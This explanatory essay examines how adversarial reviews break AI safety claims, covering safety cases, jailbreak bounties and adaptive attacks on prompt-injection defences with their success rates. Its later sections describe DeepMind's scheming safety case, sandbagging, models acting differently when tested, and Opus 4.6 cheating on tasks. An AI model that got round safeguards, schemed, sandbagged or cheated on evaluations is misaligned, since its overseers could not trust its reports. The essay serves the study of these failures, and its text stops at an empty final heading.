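# Why successive adversarial reviews keep breaking AI safety claims that were declared closed

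## Safety claims, safety cases and what "closed" means

A safety claim states that a particular system has a particular safety property under specified conditions. On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a model, Claude Fable 5, as "safe for general use" and reported that an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A universal jailbreak is a single way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests. Three days after the release, the US government put the model under export controls, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards in a narrower way, getting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

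Both reports can be true. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as refusal training or a classifier that blocks requests, and a jailbreak is any way of prompting that gets past them. The Amazon researchers had a jailbreak, but not a universal one, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that nobody had found a universal one by June 30. At launch, Anthropic had also written that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards one in brief initial testing. Still, a customer who took "safe for general use" to mean that nobody could get past the safeguards was wrong from the first day. Hall's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the bug-bounty firm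 0DIN worked on Fable 5 at release, down from 91 on the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. This is the firm's own count, and it includes jailbreaks of any kind, not only universal ones.

Much of the trouble with safety claims comes from this gap between their wording and how people interpret it. A claim's scope is the set of conditions under which it is meant to hold: the system and version, the setting, the adversary, the threshold and the length of time. A claim is closed when its owner has declared it complete and sees no further work to do on it. Anthropic did not close the question of universal jailbreaks in June, since testing continued. Its judgment that the safeguards were "robust enough for a general release" was closer to closed, because the release depended on it.

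A red team is a group of people or a set of programs that attacks a system, with permission, to find its failures. Adversarial review is a broader term for any examination that aims to show that a claim fails. The reviewer may attack the system or the argument, so an engineer who shows that a risk report's conclusion does not follow has carried out an adversarial review without testing the model.

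### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The scope includes an expiry condition, which requires the developer to write a new case once later improvements to the model exceed a stated margin. The burden of proof falls on the developer, because the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Test results or a checklist of good practice do not meet that burden on their own, because the developer must also explain why the results are enough.

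Engineers often set out the explanation in a notation called Claims-Arguments-Evidence. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, use it for an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Their subject is cyberattacks. A much smaller example on the same lines looks like this:

- Top claim: the system does not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities.
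  - Subclaim 1: it does not do so at finding them.
    - Evidence 1: on a set of vulnerability-finding tasks, non-experts using the system scored below a baseline set by apprentices.
  - Subclaim 2: it does not do so at exploiting them.
    - Evidence 2: on a set of exploitation tasks, non-experts using the system again scored below the apprentices' baseline.

The arguments connect each line to the next. Goemans and colleagues call the step from the top claim to the subclaims decomposition, and it depends on a side-claim that the two parts cover the whole. The step from a subclaim to a test is substitution, which uses performance on the tasks as a proxy for performance in the world. This works only if the tasks and test conditions resemble real ones. Most readers of a safety case look at the evidence, but the whole case also depends on the side-claims, which are easier to miss.

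A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the step from evidence to claim. Suppose the apprentices had four hours for the vulnerability-finding tasks and the non-experts had one. The scores in evidence 1 would still be accurate but would no longer give much support to subclaim 1.

The published template also has a gap. Another branch includes the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this claim rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The evidence consists of monitoring for new kinds of attack, a procedure for revising the safety case, and the developer's readiness to respond. The objection seems right, because all three items concern what the developer will do once a novel attack turns up, whereas the claim is that the system poses no such risk. Goemans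 and colleagues did, however, offer the template as a proof of concept and warn that some of its claims could turn out false.

### From nuclear licences to AI models

Britain introduced safety cases in response to accidents. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) recounts that after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, Britain passed the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licensing and with it the requirement to produce a safety case. The offshore oil industry followed after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first, which was that the law should require every operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Regulations requiring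 this were introduced in 1992.

Air-traffic services write safety cases, but aircraft certification does not require them, and Sujan and colleagues point out that this side of aviation still has extremely low accident rates. They found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted safety cases because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit, which is a sensible but fairly modest reason.

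Older industries also learned to doubt claims that a safety case was complete. Wilkinson (2002), an offshore safety official, wrote in *Safety Cases* that few if any could count as complete, because reviewers keep finding things to improve. He also thought the system needed a competent, independent regulator with the power to stop the activity, so that operators would write their cases expecting a challenge.

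The original manufacturers of the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, prepared its safety case. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), by the judge who led the official review, describes how they handed over the "completed" document and obtained sign-off during a PowerPoint session. Forty per cent of the risks in it were still open or badly mitigated, including fuel close to hot pipes in a bay without fire suppression. In September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire there on the aircraft XV230, and all 14 people on board died. Following two safety engineers at the University of York, Haddon-Cave recommends that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe.

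AI developers and governments took up safety cases in 2024. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, began a research programme to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, using the definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. It noted that Anthropic's safety policy already planned "affirmative cases" for a higher tier of capability, and that Google DeepMind's already included a level of protection called "safety case with red team validation". AISI acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more capable models, and that researchers disagreed widely about the risks and the remedies.

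Safety engineers have welcomed AI developers' interest in safety cases but criticised the cases they produce. In safety engineering, a safety case begins with the design and stays in use until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues argue that the AI versions concentrate on the moment of release and amount to a statement that the developer looked for problems and found none. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they stayed in the air during testing. The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, who cannot design a language model part by part like an engine. That limitation explains why so many of their claims rely on the results of searching for problems.

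### Refuting and proving a universal claim

"The model has no universal jailbreak" is a claim about every technique that anybody could try, and "The model cannot do X" is a claim about every way of prompting or equipping the model. No number of individual cases can prove a universal claim like these, but a single case can contradict one. The philosopher Karl Popper made this asymmetry central to the theory of knowledge, and he based his account of science on it in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*.

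A safety claim is false if even one attack within its scope makes the system fail. If a team tries some of those attacks and they all fail, the team has learned only that those attacks fail. That proves the claim only if the team tried every attack in scope, which never happens with a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of just 20 fragments.

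The statement "we searched in this way, for this long, and found none" describes a past event, so it stays true whatever anyone later discovers about the system, unless the record of the search was wrong. Anthropic's statement about its bug bounty has this form, and would still have been true if a universal jailbreak had appeared the next morning. A developer can therefore close a report of a search on the day the search ends, but cannot close the universal claim that none exist by searching.

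A good search that finds no flaw can still raise confidence in a safety claim. Popper rejected inductive reasoning altogether, which few safety engineers would want to do, but the asymmetry requires only deductive logic. How much confidence should rise is a statistical question, and the answer depends on who searched. AISI counts a red team's failure as evidence for safety only alongside a positive argument that the team was capable and had good reason to try.

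Not every safety claim is universal. A developer can prove that a model refused all 400 prompts on a fixed list, on one occasion, by running all 400. Other claims are about rates. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier and stated that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. One successful attack would not disprove that figure.

Even a clear universal claim can be hard to refute in practice, because people have to agree that the counterexample is genuine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* separates his simple logic of refutation from the much messier task of deciding which observations to accept. Popper conceded that a determined defender can always avoid refutation, for instance by changing a definition after the fact. He proposed a methodological rule forbidding such moves, and later added that the parties must agree beforehand on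 what would count as a refutation.

Fable 5 is a fair test of that advice. The launch announcement included the word "universal", so Anthropic could deny, without redefining anything, that the Amazon result contradicted its statement. "Safe for general use" is much harder to settle because it doesn't specify what observation would count against it. Anthropic's defence was that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, which bears on how much harm the bypass could do. But "safe for general use" sets no severity threshold, so it is unclear whether a model with a low-severity bypass still counts as safe.

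### Four outcomes of a review

People often say that a review "broke" a claim when they mean quite different things. It helps to keep four outcomes apart.

| Outcome | What the reviewer has established | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shown false | There is a counterexample within the claim's scope. | The manufacturers' safety case called the Nimrod safe, and XV230 caught fire through a risk left open in it. |
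| Unsupported | The evidence and argument do not justify the claim, which may still be true. | Feakins and colleagues found no argument beneath the claim of no risk from novel cyberattacks. |
| True but read too broadly | The claim holds within its scope, and fails where readers had stretched it. | Some readers could take "no universal jailbreak found" to mean "no jailbreak", and Amazon's researchers had one. |
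| Survived | A serious attempt turned up neither a counterexample nor a gap, as of a given date. | A bug bounty of over 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic still knew of none on June 30, 2026. |

The first two are the easiest to confuse, partly because they can lead to the same decision. If a system counts as unsafe until someone makes the case for it, neither an unsupported claim nor a false one justifies releasing it. They differ in what it takes to discover them. The Nimrod safety case was unsupported from the day it was signed off, and anyone could have established that by going through its list of open risks, but it was shown to be false only when an aircraft caught fire.

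The Fable 5 claim appears in two rows of the table because its wording survived but a common reading of it did not. A fair review has to state whether it judged the wording or the impression it left, since the result depends on that choice. It should also date the finding that the wording survived, because by the end of June the public had had only about three days with the model. Anthropic had suspended access for all users after the government's order of June 12. On June 30 Anthropic said that expert researchers were still attacking the model and that it expected them to find more jailbreaks.

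## Safeguards reported as robust and later broken, 2017 to 2026

Anthropic expected researchers to find more jailbreaks in Fable 5, an expectation consistent with nearly a decade of precedent. Since 2017, reviewers have repeatedly broken defences that looked strong when they were published. Around 2025, breaking a few well-defended models began to take an expert hours instead of minutes, mainly for requests about biological weapons.

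### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

The early cases involved programs that label pictures. Altering an image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, can make such a program mislabel it. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and one family of defences tried to detect and reject these images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten of the published detection methods they tested. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defences accepted at a single machine-learning conference and circumvented most of them.

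An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence it faces. A defence that stops only existing attacks may do nothing against an adaptive one, and by 2020 many researchers were trying to include adaptive attacks when testing their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke thirteen of these defences. This result is harder to dismiss than the earlier ones because the defences' developers knew the standard advice and had tried to follow it.

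These counts are not failure rates, because the reviewers chose which defences to attack, and a team that tries to break a defence and can't has little to publish. The reviewers also did not break every defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) credit one approach with meaningful robustness. It trains a classifier on attacks that the training program keeps re-optimising against that classifier. This protects only against the kinds of attack included in the training.

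### Twelve language-model defences, October 2025

When researchers turned to language models, their testing got worse. Many replayed a fixed list of attack prompts that had worked on earlier models. Others ran a general-purpose attack program with a small computing budget and did not adapt it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues call this "strictly worse" than the practice of a decade earlier.

They retested twelve recent defences to find out how much the weak testing had missed. Some aim to stop jailbreaks. Others aim to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, so that the model acts against its user. For most of the twelve, the original reports said that almost no attacks succeeded.

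| Approach | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
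| Separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% each |
| Separate filter model | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| Check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knew the design |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that only 2% of attacks succeeded on a fixed benchmark of prompt injections. The adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the benchmark's stock attacks. Those low figures remain accurate for the attacks tested, but they did not show that the defences were robust.

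Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. Three were automated: one used the model's gradients, one used reinforcement learning, and one searched through variations of its own prompts. The fourth was a crowd of over 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, the team picked the attacker it expected to do best, and it checked the successes by hand because automated graders can be fooled. On a subset of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, and the people, taken together, succeeded every time. Because this compares hundreds of people with one program, it is weak evidence about whether a typical tester would do better than the program. But a developer who has run only automated attacks should expect people to find more.

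Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, later presented the work at USENIX Security in 2026. Model Armor is a Google product, so some of the researchers were helping to break their own company's defence.

These results are a limited guide to judging a commercial safeguard. The attackers had ample computing power because the aim was to learn whether each defence could be broken at all, and Nasr and colleagues count a defence as broken even if the attack takes a day on a cluster of processors. Cryptographers hold their systems to this standard, but it is severe for a filter whose main job may be to stop amateurs, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. The success rates also come from different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% does not show that it is the best of the twelve.

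The paper recommends that researchers spend time trying to break their own defence by hand before publishing it, then release the code in a form that other people can easily attack. Companies should keep using human red teams and give them the details of every defence in the system. Developers should also avoid treating the paper's automated attacks as a new target to beat, since passing them is necessary for robustness but far from sufficient. On this view, the best result an evaluation can deliver is to "fail to prove that the defense is broken" after trying as hard as possible to do so.

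### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

*The Attacker Moves Second* does not establish how much effort a break takes. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers provide better evidence on this, because people attacked successive versions and Anthropic recorded the hours they spent. The classifiers are separate models that check users' messages and the main model's answers, and block exchanges that could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

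Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a bug bounty on a prototype. Testers received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer them all. They claimed that in over 3,000 estimated hours of testing "no red teamer found a universal jailbreak" that could extract as much detail as an unguarded model would give "across most target queries".

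The evidence came from 183 active testers, who submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level, although Sharma and colleagues thought that many of the high scorers had exploited the grading more than the safeguard. When the graders required full detail, no report answered more than five. The figure of 3,000 hours is cautious, since the central estimate was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), but that estimate relied on testers' own reports of their time and may be too high.

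The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make it nearly useless as a product. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the bounty hunters never attacked it. The evidence for it came from automated tests, in which it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers* distinguishes an "early" system from the "enhanced" one, but a hurried reader could still think that a single system had survived 3,000 hours of attack and hardly ever refused a harmless request, when no such system existed at the time.

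One report in the bounty at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a deployment fault that let the model send up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged the answer as harmful. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report because the classifier had worked. That is fair for a claim about classifiers, but customers buy the whole system, and the report would arguably be a counterexample to a claim about that system.

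#### The public demonstration

On February 3, 2025, Anthropic announced the results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and invited anyone to attack a guarded model over the following week. The announcement repeated that testers had found no universal jailbreak, and warned that the classifiers "may not prevent every universal jailbreak". This time the test had eight questions, all about chemical weapons, and the 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on them.

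Nobody answered all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic had not declared universal jailbreaks out of reach, but anyone who inferred that from the bounty's result was proved wrong within a week by a search of about the same size. Anthropic pointed out that the demonstration was easier for attackers than real use would be. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real criminal could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could have patched them. Both points are reasonable, but they concern how hard the break would be in practice and don't change the fact that one existed.

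#### The version of January 2026

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked the previous generation of classifiers again and then tested three successors. Testers again had eight questions about weapons. The paper counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

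| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | none in the bounty |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | none |

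Cunningham and colleagues reported that in 1,736 hours of human red-teaming of the production version, "no attack on this system successfully elicited responses to all eight target queries" in detail comparable to an undefended model's. They called this the strongest robustness of any system they had evaluated. The system also refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so this time the low refusal rate and the human red-teaming results came from the same system.

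The claim is accurate, but the comparison behind "strongest" rests on very few events. Suppose the production version were no better than the two-stage version, which had 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 on average. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, testers would find one or none about 48% of the time, and they found one. The zero in the last column is similarly weak evidence. At the previous generation's rate of 4 universal attacks in 695,000 attempts, testers would find none in 198,000 attempts about a third of the time. These estimates are rough because real attempts are not independent, since testers keep working on partly formed ideas, and because Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty's payment structure between systems. The production version may well be stronger, but one vulnerability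 is too few to say by how much.

The two-stage version shows that zeros of this kind can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote, but not in the table, that expert red teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The paper also uses "universal" inconsistently. Another footnote defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of target questions, while the headline result concerns attacks that get answers to all eight. The one high-risk vulnerability in the production version yielded answers to at least six of the eight at half detail. Six is a majority, so that attack arguably counts as universal under the footnote's definition, though not under the headline's wording. The headline result is therefore worded precisely enough to withstand the objection, but most people would shorten it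 to "no universal jailbreak", which is not precise enough.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an automated attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026). *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later found that the attack got past the deployed classifiers on three Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, which the January system was built to guard.

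### Where breaking a model became more expensive

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of models released up to October 2025. The Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested, and these jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Claude Fable 5, released later, is a possible exception.

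The same testers timed how long an expert needed to get around the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system, but over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, on the later one, which required inventing a new jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

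The 40-fold figure compares how long one team took to break two systems in one category of harm, so it would be a mistake to project it forward as a trend. The classifier record also shows attacks taking longer. Universal attacks on Anthropic's previous generation took 27 hours on average, and the only one found against the exchange classifier took 100. But the amount of effort differs sharply. Seven hours of expert work is very little beside the thousands of hours that went into Anthropic's bounties, which suggests that crowd hours and specialist hours should not be compared directly.

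Safeguards kept failing, though breaking them took more effort in some cases and remained easy in others. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Even within a single model, requests outside biological misuse were often much easier to get through. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are especially hard to protect because users can remove the refusal training and turn off any filters, and the developer can't patch copies it doesn't host.

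More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. In a public attack competition, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. The Institute attributes the differences mostly to how much work a company puts into its defences and where it deploys them. A developer's good result on biological weapons therefore gives little reason to expect good results in other areas.

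### Covert tests of four chatbots, 2026

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, wrote in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that "no current generative AI systems are immune" to misuse, even with safeguards. In spring 2026 it tested some of the less heavily safeguarded topics. Its investigators posed as members of the public and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks. They gave two of the chatbots a scenario about explosives and two a scenario about the electrical grid.

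GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, reports that all four chatbots produced feasible information for an attack, each in under 12 hours. The safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got round them with common techniques. The chatbots assembled existing information into plans within hours, work that GAO says would otherwise take weeks or months. GAO checked the plans through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

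The tests concern a loose assumption that a chatbot prevents harm when it refuses a dangerous request. They did not refute a precise published claim, as the February 2025 demonstration could have, because the companies had never claimed that nobody could misuse their products. Brinsa, a commentator who runs an AI consultancy, reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026) that the investigators' prepared prompts failed on all four platforms and that only their improvised follow-ups succeeded. A test using only the prepared prompts would have given every platform a perfect score.

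Brinsa also reports that OpenAI, in its reply to GAO, said it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that three fell short of its current policy. That is a failure rate below 1%, yet GAO still got a plan it considered viable. Both findings can be true because OpenAI graded each response separately, while GAO judged what an attacker had at the end. A developer that reports only the share of bad responses can therefore report a very low failure rate even when a conversation goes badly wrong.

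GAO's evidence has other limits. *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) reports that investigators ran the experiment once on each platform and did not disclose which platform produced which plan, so readers cannot rank the four companies or estimate how often a similar attempt would succeed. Still, an attempt succeeded on each of the four platforms, in a few hours, with techniques that GAO considered common. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, but checking this would require new attacks.

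## Written risk arguments that outside reviewers found unsupported

Outside reviewers have shown several times that a written argument for a system's safety can fail without any new attack on the system. In some cases, the reviewers still agreed with the argument's conclusion.

### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod safety case was produced between April 2001 and March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to passages from Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlap, since H73, the fire hazard that destroyed the Nimrod XV230, was in both. The Ministry of Defence's project team and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, were both misled at the handover in 2004.

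Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was some evidence of safety, but the safety case was meant to find dangers the record had not revealed. Someone who already believes the aircraft is safe has little reason to worry about an open hazard, since the safety case seems only to confirm that belief.

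BAE Systems apologised and accepted "full responsibility" for failings in how it had applied its own procedures (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*). In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, the Defence Secretary also accepted that his ministry had failed in its duty, and said he was certain that the Nimrod "remains safe to fly". He cited the steps taken since the accident and the personal assurances of the head of the Royal Air Force. The steps included an end to air-to-air refuelling and more thorough inspections. Personal assurances are much weaker support, especially three years after the loss of an aircraft that people had assumed to be safe.

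### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in the paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concluded that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. This is an inability argument, so DeepMind did not have to show that the model's goals were good. The argument has two branches:

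- **What severe harm requires.** A misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is operating in. DeepMind supported this with published research and its own threat modelling.
- **What the model lacks.** The model does not have both abilities. DeepMind supported this with tests on tasks meant to stand in for the real abilities.

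The first branch is that severe harm requires both top human-level stealth and situational awareness. The second is that at least one of the two is absent. Together they imply that severe harm does not occur. The logic is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt at least one of the branches.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked the logic, looked for counterexamples, graded the evidence and worked out ways the model could cause harm. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counteract the safety case authors' bias towards their own conclusion.

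#### Undefined terms

DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In a separate paper, it had described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity and left it to society to set the exact threshold. Barrett and colleagues replied that without a social consensus, it was up to DeepMind to state the scale of harm it meant. To proceed with the review, they defined severe harm as a single incident causing over $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

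The system was also unspecified, since "the model" could mean the trained model alone or the model with its tools, long-term memory and the software that lets it act. The setting, "internal deployment", could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Search. An error that would be contained in a research team could affect billions of people if it reached one of those products.

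The wording of the claim also varied. In the abstract, DeepMind described the models as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. Its diagram of the argument made a stronger and broader claim, that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", and did not mention scheming. Before the review began, DeepMind told the reviewers that it had intended the broader claim, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The case therefore depends partly on oversight, although DeepMind presented it as an argument about inability.

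#### A premise with counterexamples

DeepMind argued that an AI under oversight similar to that of employees would need top human-level stealth, because ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. It labelled the support for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found no worked example or formal threat model, only a short paragraph that they considered an intuitive analogy.

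The reviewers then offered two counterexamples. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, an ordinary change went through a privileged channel and the usual controls failed to stop it, with no stealth required.

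CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that neither event significantly harmed humanity, but only because DeepMind set no threshold for "severe harm". Its other possible reply, that both events were accidents whereas its premise concerned sabotage, is weaker. A saboteur could presumably use a channel that lets through a catastrophic mistake, and could pass the sabotage off as a mistake.

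Without the stealth premise, the argument would be weaker but could still work. The first branch would reduce to H → A, and DeepMind would have to show, without relying on the stealth tests, that the model lacks situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues thought H → A was poorly supported too. The research DeepMind cited showed at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, and did not establish "basic" awareness as the minimum needed for severe harm.

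#### What the tests supported

Barrett and colleagues graded the test results by asking how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without dangerous stealth fails a set of tests 95% of the time. If a model with dangerous stealth fails them only 5% of the time, a failure favours the claim by 19 to 1. If such a model fails them half the time, perhaps because the tasks are unlike the work in which it could hide its actions, a failure favours the claim by less than 2 to 1.

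The reviewers gave grades instead of numbers because they thought the probabilities were too subjective and the tests too closely related to one another. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the broad claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in actual use. The grades for situational awareness followed the same pattern, and the safety case depends on the broad claims in both areas.

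#### Three counter-cases

A counter-case is a reviewer's structured argument that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. Barrett and colleagues wrote three, the first of which concerns DeepMind's tests. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Its situational-awareness tests covered a narrow range, and its stealth tests overlapped more than one would expect from their number. The reviewers also argued that observing a model's behaviour from outside, on specific tasks, can never alone give the assurance that a high-stakes deployment needs.

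The second counter-case is about human oversight, which DeepMind had not explained how to carry out in practice. AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more output than people can check. Copies of a model may all make the same mistake at once, and their supervisors get tired of alerts or come to trust the models too much.

In the third, the reviewers argued that product tests cannot justify deployment without evidence about the organisation and the process that built the product. They pointed to aviation, cars, nuclear power and medical devices, where regulators do not accept product testing alone.

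The third counter-case would count against nearly any AI safety case written so far, and Barrett and colleagues accept that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field more than a failing specific to DeepMind. They judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as exploratory research. As research it was unusually open, and they praised its clear structure and the publication of its tests. They found that the published case does not establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm, but they did not show that it could.

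### METR's first two reviews of Anthropic

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk reports with the company's cooperation. In the first, a practice run, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe.

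METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier version. METR calls an issue significant if it makes a claim or subclaim meaningfully uncertain without overturning the main conclusion. Some of the final issues were new, so the drop does not equal the number of issues Anthropic resolved. Anthropic (2025) confirmed that it had edited the risk report in response to its reviewers.

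A question from METR led Anthropic to find a factual error. Many AI models write out their reasoning before answering, and Anthropic relied partly on the absence of bad intentions in that text. The text is less informative if training has rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote there, since the model may have learned to leave things out. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

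The second review covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again put the risk at "very low but not negligible", and METR again agreed, but its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raises two major objections. The first is that the model might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, which would weaken the tests of its goals. The second is that Anthropic's assessment missed misbehaviour that METR had seen, including 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks. METR counted 5 such runs for the model's predecessor, but warned that it had not used identical methods for the two counts.

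The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR added that it would have been less sure of the conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic revised its report during the review, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues as a result.

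### The survey of 16 employees

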